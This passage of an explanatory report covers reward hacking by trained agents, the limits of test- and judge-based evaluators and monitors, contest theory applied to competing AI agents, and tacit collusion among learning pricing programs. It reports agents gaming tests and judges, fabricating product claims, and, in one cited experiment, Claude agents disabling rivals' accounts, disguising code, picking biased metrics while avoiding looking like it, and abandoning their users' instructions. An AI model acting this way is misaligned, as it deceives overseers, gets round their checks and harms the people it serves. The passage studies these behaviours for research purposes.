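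D measures how much the changes that make hacks more likely differ from the changes that make correct answers more likely. The term q · D² is never negative. Hacks contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training reinforces hacks more when they are already common.

Moya and colleagues call L leakage. It measures whether what an agent learns from the difference between correct and rejected answers also favours hacks. For example, an agent that learns to study the tests closely may get better at real repairs but improve even more at hacks, which makes L positive. If learning to do the task makes hacks relatively less likely, L is negative and can outweigh the other term.

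The simplest case is a model with three possible answers (one correct, one a hack and one that the evaluator rejects) and a separate adjustable weight for each. If the probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its weight, the formula reduces to

rate of change of log(P_hack / P_correct) = (1 − p) · (P_hack − P_correct)

Among accepted answers, whichever is more common, hacks or genuine solutions, increases its share, so hacks spread only if they start as more than half of the accepted answers. But in a language model, where the same parameters produce all the answers, this threshold can be much lower.

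Moya and colleagues simulated a simple learner (not a language model) with three starting values of q. At 0.5, correct answers became rarer throughout the recorded training. At 0.3, they became more common at first and then rarer. At 0.1, both reward and correctness improved. The reversal at 0.3 can happen because much of the early gain in correctness comes from replacing answers that the evaluator rejects. Once the evaluator accepts most answers, little of that gain remains, and the shift towards hacks outweighs it. A developer who checked correctness only at the start of that run would see it improving.

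They also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The evaluator checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. The model started with a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks (wrong answers that the evaluator accepted) and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of training, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of its answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment shows how far training can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens, because the researchers built the shortcut into every prompt.

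The simulation's starting values do not show what is safe in practice. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code*, which found that 1% cheating examples in an earlier stage of training was enough to cause severe hacking during reinforcement learning. They also cite a benchmark by Thaman that found exploits in 0.6% of cases before reinforcement learning and 13.9% after.

A developer can't reliably find the problem in the training record. Moya and colleagues prove that if the evaluator is the only source of information about correctness, the record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are hacks. The proof doesn't apply to people who read the answers, because they bring in outside knowledge. In the digit task, revealing the true result for a quarter of the accepted answers and correcting the training accordingly brought correctness to 95.2%.

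### Training against a judge

For work without tests, such as medical advice, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each question, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the evaluator. Three stronger models from different companies judged the same answers using the same rubrics, but their judgments were not used in training.

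Every 25 steps, the team measured how much of the model's newly gained credit on the criteria was rejected by all three reference judges. With the weak evaluator, the share of new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed similar increases of about 25 points in medicine. With the strong evaluator, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

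Part of the increase may occur because the model stops improving. Few of its new credits are then genuine, so the undeserved share can rise even if the model exploits the evaluator no more than before. But on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak evaluator peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong evaluator kept improving.

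The evaluators seemed closer in accuracy on the untrained model's answers, where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the reference judges on 17% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 8%. A test on ordinary answers can therefore badly underestimate how many errors an evaluator will make once a model has trained against it.

The evaluators gave credit for answers that met only part of a criterion, points that an answer merely implied, and claims that were close to the right one but too vague. These three kinds of error were about equally common, and their proportions barely changed during training, so the model does not seem to have learned new ways to exploit the evaluators. The proportions were also nearly the same for both evaluators, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

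Even an accurate evaluator can only apply the rubric it has. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the one trained with a stronger evaluator. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because the rubrics mostly gave credit for mentioning things, which encourages long answers full of claims, but their evidence is only a correlation.

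They did find a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric)]

The average is per token, and a gap near zero means the model already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four training runs, the gap closely followed the reference judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak evaluator, the gap stopped closing partway through training, at about the time the reference judges' scores peaked, but the evaluator's scores kept rising almost to the end. Moya and colleagues' proof rules out a guaranteed detector of hacks, but a developer could still use a sign like this one to decide when to stop training.

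A judge can also accept answers that no person would. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. For these search tasks, a language model compared the agent's final message with the right answer. The agent learned to fill its message with increasingly complicated code that contained no answer, and the complexity led the judge to accept it. The team stopped the hack by adding a check on the message's style.

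Froger and colleagues' evaluator agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs. But those runs came from agents built on various models, which is a much easier test than judging an agent that trains against the evaluator and keeps whatever scores well.

The Qwen Team had a similar problem with judges that read a web page's code and looked at screenshots of it. Models in training wrote longer and longer code because it raised their scores. A judge that saw recordings of someone clicking buttons and filling in forms on the page did not reward the extra length. The team used this judge to filter four attempts per task and trained a model on the selected ones, which raised its score on a human evaluation of web pages from 78 to 84. Training on selected attempts can therefore improve a model if the evaluator is hard enough to fool.

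### How often agents hack

Cheating is common on long tasks. METR studied agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), at least 16% of runs scored as successful on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The judge in Bhandari and colleagues' study of Terminal-Bench labelled less than 1% of passing attempts as hacks, but the tasks and detection method were different.

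Agents may often try to hack an evaluator and still rarely succeed. *SWE-Marathon* reports an audit of 20 tasks in which agents tried to hack 15 and produced an exploit on 10, but none of the exploits earned any reward. The benchmark's evaluators combine several kinds of check, which gives agents more to attack but also makes it harder to satisfy every check at once. Other benchmarks are less secure. *Terminal Wrench*, a study cited in *SWE-Marathon*, found that agents could hack the evaluators in more than 15% of tasks across five benchmarks.

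*SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between an agent's visible and hidden test scores. Nearly every agent did well on the visible tests, but Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 points lower. The gap tended to be larger on bigger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps.

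Most of this gap arises without deliberate cheating. When Zhao and colleagues classified the programs, they found that deliberate exploits like the compiler's table of answers were rare. More often, an agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because it could not group records by a column from another table. In this report's terms, such a program is a false pass without intent, but a developer who selects by the visible score still receives it.

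More thorough visible tests helped only sometimes. After Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points. They suggest that better tests help agents that could already do the work but lacked feedback. When the work is too hard, extra tests may only give an agent more tests to fit.

ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published in 2025, separates cheating from poor work by using tests that contradict the written task. An agent that follows the task must fail, so every pass counts as a hack. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents cheat when honest work cannot succeed. It is weaker evidence about solvable tasks, where an agent can earn the same score honestly.

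### Can evaluators keep pace?

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed evaluator can keep working as models improve. Developers want an evaluator that can run at scale, reflects what the user wants and resists manipulation. According to the Qwen Team, most methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests run easily at scale and are fairly hard to fool, but they check only part of what the user wants. AI judges also run easily at scale and can check more, but they are easier to fool. Human experts are too slow and expensive. The team concludes that developers must keep rebuilding the evaluator as the model learns.

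Its main experiment supports this. The team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that read each run's full record and penalised suspicious steps, such as opening the published fix. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts, and the team added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three software benchmarks.

| Share of runs | Without monitor | With monitor |
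|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no sign of a shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell by almost eight points. A developer comparing the two models only by test scores would have kept the one that hacked.

This result is weakened by the use of the same monitor to train the model and to measure the improvement. If the model had learned shortcuts the monitor didn't recognise, they would be missing from the table. This is a real possibility, since Zhao and colleagues cite a test of 517 agent records in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks.

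The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, under which no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a given way. The theorem is weak support for the claim, because an evaluator needs to judge only the programs it is given and can reject any it cannot verify, as formal proof checkers do.

Some of the other evidence is more encouraging. In the rubric study, undeserved credit from an unchanging evaluator showed no upward trend. But the model in training was far weaker than its evaluator, while the Qwen Team's claim is about models that become more capable than their evaluators. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* addresses that case and reports that weaker models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, can find and repair flaws in evaluators, and that stronger agents then succeed less often at hacking them. However, a repair that blocks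 an exploit can also make the evaluator reject legitimate solutions or change the task.

An evaluator can also appear robust because nothing has put it under pressure. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, examined an evaluator from their earlier work. Their agent designs a prediction program and gives reasons for its choices, such as that a customer's income is an important input. The evaluator tests each reason by removing that input and retraining the program. If accuracy drops, the evaluator counts the reason as good, and the score is the average drop over all the reasons.

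An agent could raise this average by giving fewer reasons. If one of eight reasons has no effect on accuracy, leaving it out raises the score by a factor of 8/7, or 14%, without improving the program. Lee and colleagues first asked whether the evaluator had influenced the search enough to make this worthwhile:

pressure ratio = average of (weight × evaluator's score) / standard deviation of accuracy

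In the original set-up, the ratio ranged from 0.007 to 0.089 across the six tasks, so differences in accuracy almost entirely determined which designs the search favoured. One cause was a rule that reduced the evaluator's weight depending on the program's accuracy, which cut the average weight from 0.088 to 0.030 on a credit-scoring task. The absence of gaming in the earlier work is therefore not evidence that the evaluator could resist it.

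Lee and colleagues then raised the weight until the ratio reached about 42 to 64. The agent still did not shorten its lists of reasons unless they explained the scoring and told it to give fewer. They do not count this as proof of robustness either, because the agent's feedback never included the number of reasons and each search lasted only 16 to 19 rounds, so the agent had little chance to discover that giving fewer reasons would raise its score.

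When the agent could test up to four inputs per round before submitting its design, it gave fewer reasons on four of the six tasks, and a larger share of them passed. The reasons held up less well on new data than without this testing, though part of the decline may come from how the evaluator scores small programs. The result is preliminary because the study used one model and three runs per setting. But an agent that can consult the evaluator before submitting can try several answers and keep the one that scores best, which is best-of-N inside a single attempt. A developer who counts attempts would not see how much selection happened within each one.

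## What changes when agents know they are competing?

An agent can game an evaluator without knowing it has rivals. Suppose the hotel's developer now tells the five agents about each other and says only the best fix will earn a reward. Economists have studied incentives like this in people since the 1980s, and their theory suggests what to look for in AI agents.

### How a prize for rank draws out effort

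Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen set out the basic model in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). Two equally able workers each produce an output equal to their effort plus some luck. Whoever produces more gets a prize W₁, and the other gets a smaller prize W₂. More effort raises a worker's chance of winning but has a cost, C(e). Each worker then chooses the effort e at which

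C′(e) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, which measures how often a little more effort would decide the contest. If each worker's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, g(0) is about 0.28/σ. Doubling the spread of luck therefore halves the incentive, and the employer has to double the gap between the prizes to restore it.

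For workers who don't mind risk, a contest with the right gap between the winner's and loser's prizes produces as much effort as paying each worker the exact value of their output. The employer only needs to know who did better, which is often easier to judge than how well each worker did.

Ranking also cancels any luck that the contestants share. If bad weather changes both outputs by the same amount m, then

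(e₁ + u₁ + m) − (e₂ + u₂ + m) = (e₁ + u₁) − (e₂ + u₂)

where u₁ and u₂ are the workers' individual luck. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey showed in 1983 that contests do better than individual pay when the shared luck is large enough. Reinforcement learning uses the same cancellation when it compares each attempt with its group's average, so that a hard task doesn't count against every attempt at it.

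### What contests cost

Lazear argued in 1989 that employers should narrow the gap between prizes where workers can harm each other, because relative scoring rewards sabotage. Sabotage is less useful in a large contest, since damaging one rival leaves the rest unharmed.

Contests also encourage gambling. Suppose a safe fix scores 90, while a complete redesign scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. An agent maximizing its average score chooses the safe fix. But if it competes with four agents that choose the safe fix, the redesign wins 50% of the time, while the safe fix would tie with the other four and win only 20%. The redesign is the better choice whatever the other four do. This can suit a developer who keeps only the best of five attempts, because at least one of five redesigns succeeds 97% of the time. But the same incentive does harm if the gamble is a shortcut that the evaluator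 catches only half the time.

A third cost is that contestants may give up when they have many rivals. In a model by Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. If the prize is worth V to each of n contestants, each of them spends

V · (n − 1) / n²

When the prize is worth 100, each contestant puts in 25 units of effort against one rival, 16 against four rivals and 9 against nine. Total effort rises from 50 to 80 to 90, but a developer who keeps only one attempt gets little from the effort put into the others.

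### Programmers and fruit pickers

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) looked for this loss of effort in 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve timed problems. The site divided entrants into groups of varying size, which allowed comparisons between similar contests with more and fewer rivals.

Average scores fell as the number of entrants rose, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker effort. But each additional entrant also added a chance of an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more on problems that called for knowledge from a single field. On problems that combined several fields, entrants couldn't easily tell which approach would work, so the extra chances outweighed the lost effort and the best score rose.

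A developer who runs agents separately can add more of them for extra chances at a good result without discouraging the others, because the agents don't know how many rivals they have. Telling them the number would risk that advantage if they react as the programmers did.

Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found a different problem on a British fruit farm, which they describe in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (2005). In the first half of the season, the farm paid its pickers by relative speed:

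hourly pay = w · (own kilograms per hour / group's average kilograms per hour)

Here w is the pay of an average picker. If everyone picked twice as fast, nobody would earn more. Halfway through the season, the farm switched to a rate per kilogram that didn't depend on how much the others picked. Among the 142 workers who picked under both schemes, productivity rose by more than half, from about 5 kilograms an hour to about 8.

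Under the first scheme, each picker's speed lowered the others' pay, and people picked more slowly when they worked alongside more of their friends. They held back only where they could see each other. The change of scheme made no difference for one type of fruit, which grew on tall plants that hid the pickers from view. This suggests that the pickers were enforcing restraint on each other rather than simply being kind. They also met every day, so anyone who picked faster had to face the others again. Coding agents that work once, in separate copies of the program, can't see each other and won't meet again.

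### Does a prize matter to an AI agent?

Lazear and Rosen's formula assumes that contestants would rather avoid effort and that they want the prize. If an agent has no aversion to extra work, it has no reason to hold back, so a prize cannot make it work harder. If the agent doesn't value the prize, the gap W₁ − W₂ has no effect on its behaviour. The developer pays for the computing, but this affects the agent's choices only if its training or instructions discourage long attempts.

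Promises of money seem to have little effect. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting the zeros in a table. Offering pay for each correct answer had no detectable effect on accuracy. Half of the tasks left little room for improvement, since the models already averaged 90% or more. On small sudokus they averaged only 25%, but they may have lacked skill rather than effort.

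*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used prizes that the models had reason to prefer. Seven models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities from illness, and each model's choices formed a consistent ranking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for what the prompt called a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. AI judges that didn't know the prize compared entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. They preferred the entries written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

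The models could do better when asked. With an added appeal that stressed the importance of the competition and of performing well, their entries were preferred 76.8% of the time. These entries were longer, and the judges tended to favour length, so part of the gain may be style. A separate blind assessment also found deeper arguments in the essays and more fluent translations, but the experiment did not measure honesty.

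The models could therefore have tried harder, but the prize didn't lead them to. They did take the prize into account, since judges rated their entries worse when the prize was harmful than when there was none. But both versions in each comparison mentioned a competition, so the results don't show the effect of knowing about rivals by itself.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence to the contrary. Its prompts, which included outside rewards and threats, changed the models' reported motivation, which correlated strongly with effort and performance. But a model might report more motivation for tasks it is good at, so the correlation doesn't show that the prompts improved the work.

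### Telling agents that the loser will be removed

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger threat. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed each question over several rounds and saw each other's earlier proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt told them that only one could win and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". Some discussions had a fair judge, an AI that commented on the correctness, clarity and novelty of each proposal after every round.

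The team measured accuracy on search questions with known answers. For research questions and persuasive essays, an AI checked the claims against web searches and gave a factuality score from 0 to 1. Another AI scored competitive behaviour, which covered boasting, flattery, alarmist language and attacks on other agents.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge |
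|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Search questions: competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research questions: competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat changed style most clearly, and boasting increased more than any other behaviour. Accuracy on the search questions fell slightly, while factuality fell much further. The drop in factuality may partly reflect the change in style, since an essay full of exaggerated claims will fail more fact checks even if its main argument is no worse.

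In the basic version, the agents got no feedback between rounds, so nobody rewarded their boasting. When a fair judge commented on the work itself, competitive behaviour fell by 40% to 60%. Factuality partly recovered, but accuracy on the search questions halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need. A biased judge, which praised some agents regardless of their answers, led to more flattery.

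The prompt combined rivalry with a threat of removal, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the change. The prompt in an ordinary best-of-N run doesn't have to mention either.

Rivalry may be more dangerous where buyers reward false claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI merchants wrote product listings. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' current listings, and some prompts stressed winning or beating a rival. Under this pressure, the models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, even though they were instructed to be honest. The simulated buyers preferred listings with more attractive features, so merchants benefited from inventing them.

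This rate doesn't show how much the rivalry added, because a merchant that knows only some of a product's features might make up others even without rivals. But the incentive clearly mattered. In a second version, buyers' complaints lowered a merchant's reputation and therefore its sales, and the merchant received a short note prompting it to reconsider whenever its score fell. These merchants fabricated much less, while those that could lie without penalty kept doing so. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt didn't produce the same self-correction.

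Agents can also keep misbehaving when it hurts their results. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents picked content to earn points and could see each other's standing. The three that picked harmful content least often took the top three places, and the two that picked it most often came last. Nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful picks, yet being penalized for them didn't make the agents avoid harmful content in the next round. The correlation between good conduct and success was 0.55, which could be due to chance with only ten agents.

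None of these experiments gives coding agents a task with reliable tests and changes only what they know about their rivals. The hotel's developer could run such an experiment by telling one group of agents about their rivals and telling a second group nothing. Hidden tests would show whether the first group's fixes were better, and a record of the agents' steps would show whether that group cheated more.

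### Training agents to win

An agent that doesn't value a prize can still learn to win if its training rewards winning. An early study, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Competing AI*, simulated this with simple prediction programs that competed for users. Each user chose one program, and only that program learned from the user's data. The probability of choosing program i was proportional to

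e^(α · qᵢ)

where qᵢ is 1 if the program predicts correctly for that user and 0 otherwise. At α = 0, users chose at random and the programs stayed alike. When α was large, four programs that classified hand postures each became good at one or two postures and bad at the rest. Their accuracy over the whole population fell.

Users could still benefit, because informed users chose the program that suited them. In one test with the same postures, users got the best predictions with 16 programs. With more, each program had too little data to learn from. The programs had no information about their rivals, so competition changed only the data they learned from. Honesty and style were not factors, and users rewarded actual accuracy.

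Audiences can reward other things. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each chose the one they preferred. The model then trained on the majority's choice. It was told to stay truthful but was not told about a rival. This is the training on winners described in the last section, with an audience as the evaluator.

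The table shows how often the audience preferred the trained model's messages to the original model's, and what share of messages another AI labelled as misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Model | Task | Win rate after training | False or misleading, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sales | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Llama | Sales | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Qwen | Elections | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
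| Llama | Elections | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Qwen | Social media | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Llama | Social media | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |

Honesty declined in five of the six cases, though the AI detected no false claims in most messages. In the sixth, the model won more often and became more truthful. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in wins. Success and honesty were not closely related in these results, although El and Zou describe a trade-off between them.

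The paper's summary overstates the rise in deception that came with higher sales. It reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

Human readers also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them in 56% of 925 comparisons. This version of Llama had also learned to predict the audience's comments. Its misleading pitches had increased by only 0.3 percentage points, so false claims can explain little of its advantage. People probably preferred its pitches mostly for their more appealing style.

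Stronger pressure to win may produce more deception. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents which revised their own strategies solely to win drifted towards deceiving their opponents. Agents steered towards honesty could also win often, but deceptive strategies carried over better to new contests.

Training to win can improve quality when the evaluator checks the truth. Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*, trained two versions of a model against each other on hard maths problems. One wrote a solution, and the other read it, without the final answer, before solving the problem itself. Apart from a small bonus for format, the second model's reward was

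2c + c · (1 − a)

where c is 1 if its own answer is right and a is 1 if its rival's is. A correct answer therefore earned 2 points, or 3 if the rival was wrong. In a cooperative version without the extra point, the pair solved 46% of the test problems. Beliaev reports 61% for the competitive pair in another comparison. Both versions had the same prompt, which told the model to win by being right where its opponent was wrong, so the difference seems to come from the reward rather than the wording.

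If the rival's work stayed hidden and every attempt in a group faced the same rival result, the extra point would not affect training. Correct attempts would all earn 2 or all earn 3. This form of reinforcement learning subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so the update would be the same either way. Rivalry can affect such training only if the model can respond to what its rival did.

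The evaluator compared final answers with known ones, so a wrong answer earned no credit for being persuasive. The extra point may also have worked by giving more weight to problems where the first solution failed, which is useful practice with or without a rival. The result comes from one independent researcher and needs replication.

### When agents can reach each other's work

Contest theory predicts that competitors will sabotage each other when doing so takes little effort or risk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents did this with no prize at stake. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert a shared program into a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Only one version could remain in place. The agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing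 them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Over 120 runs per model, Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98%, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce, so the more capable models were not always gentler. In a best-of-N run, giving each agent its own copy of the program removes the opportunity for this kind of sabotage, however aggressive the agents are.

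In several runs, agents built on Mythos 5 proposed a tournament to decide which version performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and warned in its reasoning against being seen as "metric shopping". The Rust version won and, under rules the three agents had negotiated among themselves, the other two accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

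## When do learning agents collude?

Competitors in a contest can all gain if none of them tries hard. Suppose a firm sends a new bug to the same N agents every day and awards a prize worth V for the best fix. Each agent can make a low effort at no cost or a high effort at a cost c. If all make the same effort, each wins one time in N, so each earns an average of V/N per day if they all hold back and V/N − c if they all work hard. But an agent that works hard while the others hold back is sure to win, earning V − c.

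In a single round, an agent should therefore work hard whenever V − c is more than V/N. Over many rounds, the others can respond. Suppose they all hold back until one of them works hard, and from then on they all work hard forever. Economists call this a trigger strategy. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with the current one. It is low if the agent is impatient or the contest may soon end. Holding back then pays if

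(V/N) / (1 − δ) ≥ (V − c) + δ · (V/N − c) / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of an equal share of the prize in every round. The right side is the value of one certain win followed by hard competition. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − c / (V · (1 − 1/N))

With V = 1 and c = 0.2, the threshold for δ is 0.60 with two agents and 0.73 with four. If four agents have δ = 0.8, each expects a total of 1.25 from holding back and 1.00 from defecting. If δ = 0.6, the totals are 0.63 and 0.88, so the agents stop holding back.

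More rivals raise the threshold because each agent gets a smaller share of the prize while everyone holds back. Slow detection also raises it. If the others take three rounds to notice that one agent worked hard, δ³ must reach the threshold, so four agents need a δ of at least 0.90.

The formula assumes that a lone hard worker always wins, that every agent sees who worked hard, and that no agent knows which round is the last. In a known last round, nobody can be punished later, so everyone works hard. Everyone foresees this, so the threat of punishment also fails in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The threat must also be believable, which requires c to be no more than V/N. Six agents that all worked hard would each win 0.17 per round on average at a cost of 0.20, so they would not keep working hard. Even when all the conditions hold, agents may never settle on restraint,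 because working hard in every round is also stable.

Running the agents only once prevents this kind of collusion. With no next round, δ is zero, and with four agents, an agent gains by holding back only if the effort it saves is worth at least 75% of the prize. If the agents meet again but have no memory of earlier rounds, they cannot punish an agent that stopped holding back. The fruit pickers who held back, by contrast, met every day. Wiping an agent's memory is not enough if it can learn about earlier rounds from shared notes or the project's history.

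### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Most research on tacit collusion concerns markets, where holding back means keeping prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future profit from action a in situation s. After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used:

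new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is the highest entry for that situation. The learning rate α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. A program usually chose the price with the highest entry but sometimes tried a random price, which it did less often as training went on.

In the main experiment, two firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make, and each chose among 15 prices. The situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table had 225 of them. If the firms competed for a single round, the equilibrium price would be 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93.

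These settings imply a profit per firm of 0.22 at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts a rival at the monopoly price can earn about 0.41 for one round. The trigger strategy's condition has a general form:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

D is the profit from defecting, C the profit from cooperating and P the profit during punishment. The threshold here is about 0.39, so the programs' δ of 0.95 was more than high enough to make collusion profitable.

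Calvano and colleagues measured success by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Pairs that had trained together reached about 85%. To find out what kept prices high, the team forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round after training. The rival then cut its own price, and both prices gradually returned to their earlier level. The team concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, although nobody had told them to collude and they could not exchange messages. Adding firms weakened the effect, but it remained substantial with three or four.

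### Slow learning and too little exploration

The first criticism is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues report that training typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change an hour, 300,000 rounds would take 34 years. They point out that prices began to rise much earlier, but leave the question of time scale open.

A firm could shorten the wait by training its program in a simulation. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. The paper also notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

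A second criticism is that high prices can result from a failure to learn. Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price the program has just charged. A program might try a low price while its rival is also experimenting, earn little by bad luck, and record a low estimate for that price. If it rarely experiments later, it may never learn that the low price would be profitable.

Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that the seemingly collusive prices came from imperfect exploration rather than clever strategy. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, prices can stay above the competitive level after experimentation ends. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough showed no collusion.

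High prices alone do not prove collusion, so Calvano and colleagues also tested for punishment. They knew that learning programs could raise prices without it. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak had found that programs restricted output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of past rounds and so could not punish anyone. These programs restricted output even more than programs with memory did.

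### Do the programs punish each other?

In economics, collusion usually requires both high prices and a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices up and punishes those that don't. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested whether Calvano and colleagues' programs had learned such a scheme. They trained 1,024 pairs of the programs in the same market and then switched off learning.

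Prices were high again, on average 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The programs also responded to undercutting as before. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both programs returned to their earlier pattern.

But rivals reacted the same way when a program raised its price. In 960 pairs, the rival lowered its price from an average of 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this reaction in the same market. In theory, a cartel could punish any departure from the agreed price, but known human cartels have not punished members for charging more.

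The return to high prices was also weak evidence of a punishment scheme. In 914 pairs, the programs ended up in the same pattern from every possible starting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the programs with an opponent that would punish undercutting forever, and the programs still undercut it.

The most direct test was whether a program could earn more by departing from its usual behaviour. A single-round undercut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But the best possible departure, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated exactly for each program, raised profits by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one program could have gained by departing but had not discovered this.

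That calculation assumes the rival has stopped learning. A rival that keeps learning might adapt and eliminate the gain. Even so, the results show that the original punishment test cannot distinguish a cartel from two programs stuck in a habit. Customers pay the same high price in either case, but a habit is easier to disrupt.

Changing an agent's partner can disrupt collusion. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after the switch. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% and took tens of thousands of rounds to partly recover. Much of the coordination therefore depended on which programs had trained together.

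### German petrol stations

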